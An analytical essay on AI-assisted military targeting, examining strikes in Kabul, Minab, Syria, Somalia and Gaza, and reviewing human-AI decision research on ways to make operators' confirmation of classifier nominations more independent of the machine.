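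The Kabul strike can't show whether a classifier would have made the same mistake. Software that labelled the car, the men and the containers correctly still could not have told an aid worker from a bomber, but a person detector might have found the child. Researchers with access to the video could test this by running a classifier on it. There is also no public record of other suspicious cars that the analysts followed and correctly let go.

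### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

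The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next to it. In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times report on the military's preliminary inquiry, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues write that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers disappeared, and the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

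An analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

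Senior commanders also bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, according to sources cited in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The alerts were built into the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

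Accounts differ on what the planners thought the building was. One person told the Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026) that someone had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area but could not say whether officials had confused the two.

### What part AI played

Accounts of AI's role changed over the year. In March, the Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Its reporters did not establish that Maven had suggested the school, and a former senior defence official told them it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. Officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

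A week later, the Semafor report *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted sources who blamed the people who compile target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

Bloomberg's later report had a different emphasis, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, they said that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

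These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Semafor's sources mainly explained how the wrong label stayed in the records, while Bloomberg's also explained why nobody caught it later. Albergotti's argument about internet searches applies to an AI system that looks beyond the target database, but Bloomberg's sources describe Maven as passing on the label it was given.

The accounts leave open whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Planners' trust in Maven made a difference if somebody skipped a check because of a recommendation from Maven, or if the speed of the process left no time for one, but not if they would have taken the school from an existing list anyway. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if that is true, it does not settle the question, because a person can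 make the final decision and still rely on Maven.

The official findings could settle the question, but the Pentagon has withheld them. According to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first draft of the report in April, and Central Command then kept it. Cohen's sources also said that the command had restricted access to interviews with those involved, and that nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official disputed part of this, telling CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

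In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described plans to delay the report until after the midterm elections. The elections have passed, and the report still appears to be unpublished. The claim of over-reliance therefore depends on anonymous descriptions of a review that outsiders can't check.

### Why Minab looks like a shared source

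Minab would be a shared visual mistake only if a person and a classifier had each looked at the school and taken it for a military building. None of the accounts describes Maven's vision models examining the school. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The school also wasn't especially hard to recognise from above, since the analyst had noticed the change in 2019.

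The database, Maven and the later reviewers all seem to have used the same wrong label. People had classified the building years earlier, Maven apparently repeated their classification as a recommendation, and other people then approved it. An officer who saw both the database entry and the recommendation might have mistaken them for two independent pieces of evidence.

More reviewers would not have helped if they all relied on the same entry. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that military lawyers who check targets could not have exposed the error in a legal review based on the outdated classification. It adds that software may have given an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

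The age of the imagery fits this explanation less well. According to The Decoder, the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence and the entrances were there by 2016, and the Washington Post found a play area in images from 2017. If those dates are right, even the old picture probably showed signs of a school. Anyone who examined it may have missed them, perhaps because they expected to see what the label described. Albergotti also attributes the strike partly to officials' failure to recognise subtle changes in satellite images. So the wrong label was probably the main cause, with a human visual mistake contributing.

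If Bloomberg's sources are right, deference contributed too. The bypassed warnings are a separate failure. A commander who goes ahead knowing the data are old has accepted a risk, and better recognition by the person or the machine would not have changed that decision.

This kind of failure is older than Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Barnes and colleagues recall that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The Pentagon also keeps lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, which could have contradicted the target database in Minab. But former Pentagon official Wes Bryant said the lists were well known to be out of date too, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs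 a U.S. strike* (2026).

To separate the effect of the wrong label from the effect of deference to Maven, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the school, what reviewers thought of the site before they saw the recommendation, and which sites reviewers removed before the war. Nobody has published any of this.

### A vehicle that only Maven noticed

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters hit the labourers' vehicle, killing two of them. The third, Barakat,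 lost his right arm. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The strike may therefore count as a correct confirmation in the military's records.

Even if all three men were civilians, it is unclear whether Maven made a mistake, because the published account does not include the software's label or confidence score. If Maven only marked a vehicle, it was correct, and the people who judged the vehicle to be a threat made the error. If it labelled the vehicle as an enemy one, it made a false nomination.

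Maven's role is clearer here than in Minab. Nobody had noticed the vehicle before Maven detected it, so the attack probably would not have happened without the detection. The commander may still have looked at the video and independently judged the vehicle hostile, rather than deferring to Maven. A vehicle heading through the village at night, during a raid, could be hard for both people and software to interpret, which would be shared difficulty. Distinguishing deference from shared difficulty would require Maven's output and the commander's reasons for attacking.

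The record is also limited for American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said computer vision had helped identify targets. This was the first public statement that it had done so in particular strikes. Airwars notes reports of up to three civilian deaths, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The available account does not connect that casualty to a target Maven had identified.

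### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Besides single strikes, Shabibi examined a whole campaign. Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, after its developers had trained models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version of the investigation in The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

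That conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that Maven caused the increase in deaths. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This freed commanders from rules that had required, among other things, near certainty that no civilian would die. American strikes also rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019, by the military's count. If the average number of civilian deaths per strike had stayed the same, total civilian deaths would have risen by 80% without any change in how well people or software identified targets.

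Maven could still have increased the harm, for example by proposing more targets than people could check properly. It could also have made each strike somewhat safer while the looser rules increased the total harm. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in similar places, would help separate these effects, but the number of strikes Maven supported remains classified. Even a good comparison would show only whether Maven changed the amount of harm, but not how, because a rise in deaths could come from more false nominations, a lower catch rate or both.

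### Testimony about Lavender

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored people by how closely their data, such as phone use and contacts, resembled that of known militants, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10% of several hundred cases checked by hand. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

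The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers were describing what they did and the military was describing what its rules required. Neither side has published logs that would show how analysts reviewed targets.

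If the officers' account is accurate, the reviewers were not really making a second judgement. Checking a target's sex can catch a woman whom the system has confused with a male militant, but not a policeman whose contacts resemble a militant's or a man who shares a militant's nickname. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them are not militants, and five of those 100 are women. A perfect check of sex would catch the five women and miss the 95 men, a catch rate of 5%. The reviewers' behaviour is closest to deference, though they may have deferred because of how their superiors organised the work, whatever they privately thought.

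The 10% figure is the share of Lavender's nominations that checkers judged to be wrong, not the share of errors that survived review. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence files as Lavender, they would have marked some wrong nominations as correct, and the true rate would be higher. Lavender also judged people by their data rather than their appearance, so even reliable figures would be little evidence of whether operators and image classifiers misidentify the same objects.

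### Why failed strikes cannot give a catch rate

An investigation of a failed strike describes a false nomination that operators confirmed. It does not show how many other false nominations they rejected, so the same number of failed strikes is compatible with operators catching almost any share of them.

| | Army A | Army B | Army C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False nominations | 21 | 58 | 210 |
| Rejected by operators | 0 | 37 | 189 |
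| Confirmed by operators | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 64% | 90% |

Army A has a good classifier and useless reviewers, while Army C has a poor classifier and careful reviewers. An investigator with complete files on all 21 failed strikes in each army could not tell which army was which.

Counting all the strikes doesn't show how many false nominations operators rejected. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If 13 of them were shown to be unlawful, that would only establish that about 0.1% of the confirmed targets were wrong. The White House also claimed that every target was legitimate, which would mean that no errors got past the operators.

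The failed strikes that outsiders discover aren't a representative sample either. The school in Minab had been online for years, and journalists could compare satellite images and verify videos of the attack. A strike on a farmer carrying a hoe in an empty field might leave no such evidence, and the army might record the farmer as a fighter. So visual mistakes about single people probably make up a smaller share of published cases than of all failed strikes.

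Even a complete set of failed strikes would give a misleading picture of why classifiers make false nominations. In the earlier example, the classifier made 58 false nominations and about 21 survived. Suppose wrong database entries add another ten, all of which survive because the operator checks the same database. Wrong entries would then account for 15% of the false nominations but 32% of the surviving errors. The second figure is useful to an official who wants to prevent deaths, but it is little help in estimating how often the classifier misreads a picture.

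A single case can still disprove a general claim. Minab shows that several reviews by trained people can all miss the same error, and Kabul shows that hours of human observation can end in a misidentification. Measuring how often such errors happen would require records of the nominations that operators rejected as well as the ones they confirmed, and some relevant records may be gone. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians has cut most of its staff and scrapped a records database.

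## Ways to make the second judgement more independent

No single change to the confirmation step addresses every cause of correlated error. Suppose the earlier example of 1,000 civilian objects also includes ten with wrong database entries, so that about 39 errors survive confirmation. Of these, 8 occur because the operator defers to the classifier, 10 come from the wrong entries, and most of the rest come from objects that are hard for both to identify. Hiding the classifier's label from the operator can prevent only the 8 errors caused by deference, and a better camera won't prevent the 10 caused by wrong entries if everyone still trusts the database.

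### Judging before seeing the label

The usual way to reduce operators' deference to a classifier is to have them record a judgement before its label appears. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. On the third, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

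Most of that advantage disappeared when the first group saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it. At that step, only 43% of their answers were right, compared with 34% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 10 of the 74 people in the first group and 15 of the 76 in the other adopted the AI's answer outright. The others who were wrong chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. An operator in that much doubt might refuse to confirm, so these answers are not equivalent to surviving errors.

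An army that wants to benefit from the first judgement should probably let it constrain the decision to attack. It could forbid attacks on any object that the operator did not identify as a target before seeing the label. In the example, this rule would prevent all eight errors due to deference, but it would also discard correct nominations of targets that the operator could not recognise alone. In the two cases where the AI in the experiment was right, its advice helped. Only 35% of those who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63% of those who had seen the assessment.

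Professionals may stick to their first judgement even without such a rule. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight judged each image before seeing the AI's findings, and later changed only about 5% of the judgements that disagreed with the AI. These eight reported 65% of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 71% among the 11 who saw the flags from the start. The gap was widest on findings that radiologists often dispute and almost zero on the rest.

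Judging first did not improve overall accuracy, which was about 90% in both groups. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). Both groups averaged just over three minutes an image. Fogliato and colleagues had so few participants that they could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy or time. They also review experiments in which making people request the AI's advice or wait for it improved performance but took longer. A tank gunner with seconds to act may not have time for even a short delay.

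Unsure operators may adopt the classifier's label even after recording their own view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had answered a question and then saw a different answer from an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. So an operator who has written "probably a flatbed" is more likely to switch to "launcher" than one who is certain. Uncertain judgements are likely to be common on hard cases.

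Hiding the label also achieves little if operators know that the classifier nominated everything on their screen. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a similar problem. The radiologists' list of cases displayed an AI's "normal" tag before they opened the images, and some read all the "normal" cases in one program, then switched to another for the rest. Mixing in objects that the classifier did not nominate would hide which ones it did. Adding one such object per nomination would double the operator's work, but it would also measure how often the operator errs without help and might reveal some targets that the classifier missed.

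Cheaper measures can make operators more alert. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, and 13.6% when they didn't. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, suggest occasionally adding fictitious cases with wrong machine output to readers' normal work, to remind them what errors the machine makes. A weapon system that did this would need a lock to prevent anyone from firing on a planted nomination. Operators can also become too wary of the machine. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 study of automation bias includes a case involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system in which bias against the automation caused harm.

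### A different sensor, angle or moment

If the classifier and the operator would each mistake a bundle of pipes for a launcher, hiding the classifier's label from the operator won't prevent the error. The operator needs a view in which the objects that are hard to identify differ from those the classifier tends to misidentify.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two judges each err on 20% of cases. The second errs on 10% of the cases the first gets right and 60% of those the first gets wrong. Both are therefore wrong on 12% of cases, three times the 4% expected if their errors were independent. If the second judge instead erred on 30% of cases regardless of whether the first was right, both would be wrong on only 6%, even though the second judge would be less accurate overall. An army choosing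 a second sensor should therefore compare how often operators using each one accept the classifier's false nominations, because the sensor with the best average accuracy may not be the best choice.

In daylight, a colour camera can show the blade of a hoe that a thermal camera records only as a line. A low view from the side can show whether pipes have launch rails under them, and a man behind a wall may step out if the operator waits a few minutes. These suggestions are based on what sensors record, and they still need trials with operators and real classifier errors.

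Some difficulties would remain. Fog affects several kinds of camera, a tarpaulin hides the load from every side, and two frames taken a second apart are nearly identical. If engineers later feed the second sensor's images to the classifier as well, the operator's view is no longer separate from the classifier's.

Requiring two views to agree also means missing more real targets. If an operator recognises 90% of real launchers in each view, and the failures are unrelated, the operator will recognise only 81% in both.

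### Collecting more evidence instead of confirming

An army can't fly a second drone past every nominated object, but it could fly one past the types of object whose false nominations operators seldom catch. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected false marks much less often on benign masses than on coarse calcium, so a clinic might likewise send marked masses for another kind of scan.

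*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation when the specialists did not see the AI's answers and so could not defer to them. An AI and three retina specialists separately judged 6,904 eye photographs for three diseases. The researchers then took a majority vote of the AI and two specialists, so an AI false alarm stood if either specialist agreed with it. Depending on which specialists took part, the vote removed 64% to 94% of false alarms for macular degeneration and at least 99.6% of those for blocked retinal veins. The specialists also agreed with one another much less about macular degeneration.

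These figures probably overstate how well the specialists did, because the "correct" answers came largely from the same three people. Baek and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the AI, also left out images that a senior ophthalmologist could not settle. But the ranking of the diseases is plausible, and an army could build a similar ranking from tests with operators.

The system would have to route each nomination using information available at the time, such as the label "launcher" and a camera directly overhead, because the object's true type is still unknown. This would send a truck seen from above for another look even if it had been wrongly labelled a launcher with a high score, whereas sending people only low-scoring nominations would not.

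Montreuil and colleagues show that extra information is worth acquiring only if the expected reduction in error outweighs the burden of getting it. Suppose 100 objects nominated as launchers from overhead images include 40 civilian trucks, and operators looking at the same images would accept 20 of those trucks. If a low pass by another drone over each object cuts that to four, it prevents 16 wrongful attacks. At half an hour each, the 100 passes take 50 hours of flying. They also delay attacks on 60 real launchers, some of which will have moved or fired by then. Montreuil and colleagues tested their method on text retrieval and on choosing which data to buy, so an army could use it to structure this decision but would need figures from elsewhere.

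### Learning to defer and learning to complement

*Learning to defer* means training a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to hand to a person. *Learning to complement* means training the machine to do well where people do badly, usually so that the system can combine both answers. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the two in roughly this way, though some methods do both.

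One of these is a method in Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*. It uses three neural networks and a record of answers that people gave to the same cases. For a new case x, the steps are:

1. The first network estimates the probability of each possible label y from the case alone, p(y|x).
2. The second predicts how a person would answer, p(h|x).
3. The third estimates the right label if the person gave answer h, p(y|x,h).
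4. The system calculates the value of deciding alone, where u(ŷ,y) is the value of choosing ŷ when the truth is y: V(alone) = max over ŷ of Σ p(y|x) u(ŷ,y).
5. It calculates the value of asking, averaged over the answers the person might give, minus the cost c of the person's time: V(ask) = Σ p(h|x) [max over ŷ of Σ p(y|x,h) u(ŷ,y)] − c.
6. It asks the person if V(ask) is higher.

For example, suppose a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If a system gives its label a 60% probability of being correct, the expected score from deciding alone is 0.6. If a person's answer would raise that to 0.8 but asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the expected score from asking is 0.7, so the system asks.

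Wilder and colleagues train the three networks together, rather than training them separately and adding the decision rule afterwards. During training, they replace the choice of whether to ask with a fraction q between 0 and 1, and blend the two predictions in that proportion. They adjust all the networks to reduce the blend's error plus q times c. When q is close to 1, the machine's own answer hardly affects the result, so training concentrates on the cases the machine will have to decide alone.

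On 4,000 test images of galaxies, training together reduced the total loss (errors plus a penalty for asking) by an average of 39% with the simplest networks and about 9% with larger ones. On 127 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, the average gain with the larger networks was 2% or less. The gain tended to be greater when a missed cancer counted double. This is encouraging for targeting, where the two kinds of error also have very different consequences.

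The shift in errors is clearest on the slides. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. The separately trained system was wrong on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained one on none. The group contains about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement amounts to perhaps four slides. But the jointly trained system made more errors than the separately trained one in another group, where the pathologists were almost always right.

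This method can't be used unchanged in a weapon that requires confirmation, because the machine decides alone on every case it does not refer to the operator. But engineers could still train the classifier to reduce the errors that get past both it and the operator. These errors depend on the product m(x)h(x), so training could penalise each false nomination in proportion to the chance that an operator would accept it. Suppose the retrained classifier falsely nominates 10% of both easy and hard objects, where the old one nominated 2% of the easy and 40% of the hard. It now makes 100 false nominations, up from 58. Working alone, the operator accepts 4.5 of the 90 easy ones and 5 of the 10 hard ones, so 9.5 errors survive instead of 20.9. The classifier is less accurate on civilian objects, but the army makes fewer than half as many wrongful attacks. However, the operator has 42 more false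 nominations to review, and the classifier may miss more launchers.

Results from breast screening suggest how much could be gained by making the second judgement more independent. According to Alberdi and colleagues, readers in the British trial made 741 wrong decisions about cancers when working without the software. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those cases, so its correct marks could not have helped readers avoid the other 427 errors. The researchers therefore propose tuning the software to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer readers miss, even if its average accuracy doesn't improve. The equivalent for false nominations is tuning the classifier to nominate fewer of the objects that operators tend to mistake for targets.

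Giving up some of a classifier's accuracy does not always improve the team's decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained classifiers to maximise the expected score of a team in which a simulated person accepts the classifier's confident recommendations and decides the other cases alone. The expected score rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the score from actual right and wrong decisions fell in all eight comparisons that used real data, such as credit and hospital records. The simulated person was also equally accurate on every case, so Bansal and colleagues could not test whether a classifier can compensate on the cases a person tends to get wrong.

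*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to reduce overlap, which it defines as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In its model, when overlap exceeds one half, a more capable AI can make people less accurate if they give it full weight and count the shared evidence twice. An AI that supplies evidence the person lacks could therefore improve the pair's accuracy without becoming more accurate itself. However, the 643 people in the paper's data gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight, so too little trust can also be a problem.

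Prompting an existing model to think differently is much easier than retraining it, but it seems to do little. Byun and Wilder told language models to predict and correct human errors, argue against the human's reasoning, or rely on different information. Very few of these prompts improved on the human forecasts.

People also differ in which objects they confuse. Pitawela and colleagues group people by their patterns of mistakes, such as calling horses deer or trucks cars, and train a model for each group. A new user labels a small test set and gets the model for the closest group. The system then changes some of the user's answers, which would take the final decision away from an operator. But an army could use the same kind of test to avoid sending launcher nominations to operators who tend to mistake other objects for launchers.

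### Adding a second operator

Requiring two people to confirm each nomination helps less if both accept the same false ones. In the example, each operator accepts half of the 40 hard false nominations. If each accepts a random half, 10 survive, but if both accept the same half, 20 survive and the second operator removes almost no errors. Multiplying the classifier's error rate by the operator's rate twice predicts only 0.5 surviving errors per 1,000 objects.

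When both judgements are based on the same image, the second case is probably closer to the truth for many objects, since people tend to find the same pictures hard. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers agreed with 93% of first readings by another radiologist and 80% of those by the AI, though part of that gap reflects the AI's lower accuracy.

The model that Kong and colleagues use gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost when two people share evidence. If each is right 80% of the time and they combine their evidence perfectly, together they are right 88% of the time when their evidence is entirely separate, but only 81% of the time when they share four-fifths of it.

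A second operator still helps guard against slips and fatigue, which are unlikely to affect both people on the same truck. The benefit is greater if the second person has a different view, trained in a different place, and doesn't know what the first one decided. Experience may matter too, since the very experienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* were not swayed by false findings. Judging first may have a drawback, since the veterinary radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's findings asked for a colleague's opinion less often when they disagreed with it.

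A second classifier from another company may provide less independent evidence than it appears to. Ghanem points out that verification standards define independence as technical, managerial and financial separation, and two companies can meet that definition while training their classifiers on much of the same public data.

### Checking the record against something newer

To catch a wrong database entry, reviewers need separately collected evidence, and they have to trace it to its origin. A target list, a map and an intelligence summary can look like three sources even when all three come from one clerk's entry.

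The evidence also has to be recent, because an entry can be right when it is written and wrong later. If 1% of buildings changed use each year, about 7% of entries would be out of date after seven years. The school in Minab had been part of a naval base, so an old source might have matched the database even if it was separate.

One practical check would be to give an analyst a new image of the site, without the database label, and ask what the building appears to be. This would also guard against deference. If each check took 15 minutes, checking the 13,000 targets that the White House counted in the first 38 days of the war in Iran would take 3,250 hours, or about 11 analysts working eight hours a day over that period. Getting new images could cost far more than the analysts' time, and in a fast campaign the delay might matter more than either cost. An image also can't show what is inside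 a warehouse, so some entries would need a different source, such as a recent report from someone who has been there.

A disagreement has to block the target until somebody resolves it. Otherwise it may have no effect, like the analyst's note about the school in Minab. An army could test its checks by adding outdated entries to a copy of the database and counting how many the reviewers find. The evaluators would need to establish each site's true use independently, or their answer key would repeat the database's mistakes.

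### When the operator knows more than the classifier

Operators in service may have information that laboratory tests leave out, so their errors could overlap less with the classifier's than the tests suggest. Alberdi and colleagues make this point about their own trial, since radiologists at work can look at earlier X-rays and medical records. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a machine that uses a patient's vital signs and an expert who uses the patient's medical history. Giving each case to only one of them leaves the other's information unused, so a system that combines both kinds of information can do better.

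This is a good reason to ask operators for facts as well as a yes or no. An operator who reports a building site behind the wood gives the next reviewer something to check. It is a weaker reason to assume that overlap will be low, because context reduces overlap only if it bears on this truck, arrives in time and comes from outside the classifier's data. Context can also mislead, as eight hours of surveillance did in Kabul.

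Testers can determine whether context helps operators of a given system catch the classifier's errors. They would give one group of operators the maps, feeds and time they would have in service, give a similar group only the image, and compare the share of errors each group catches. If context helps as much as its defenders expect, the difference should be easy to see.

### When the image can't settle it

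A covered load of pipes and a covered launcher can look identical in the available image. The image then gives no evidence for one over the other, so anyone who chooses between them is relying on how common each is in that place. Another operator, a better classifier or more time with the same image can't change that. Medicine has similar cases, such as the cancers that experienced readers thought undetectable on a mammogram, and the 131 photographs in the retina study on which the senior ophthalmologist could not reach a decision about macular degeneration.

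The operator then has to get more evidence or hold fire. If one in ten such shapes is a launcher, attacking all of them destroys nine builders' trucks for every launcher. Holding fire spares the trucks but leaves the launcher free to shoot, so a commander whose troops are within its range may badly want a decision. Another drone can help only if it arrives before the truck leaves and can see under the cover.
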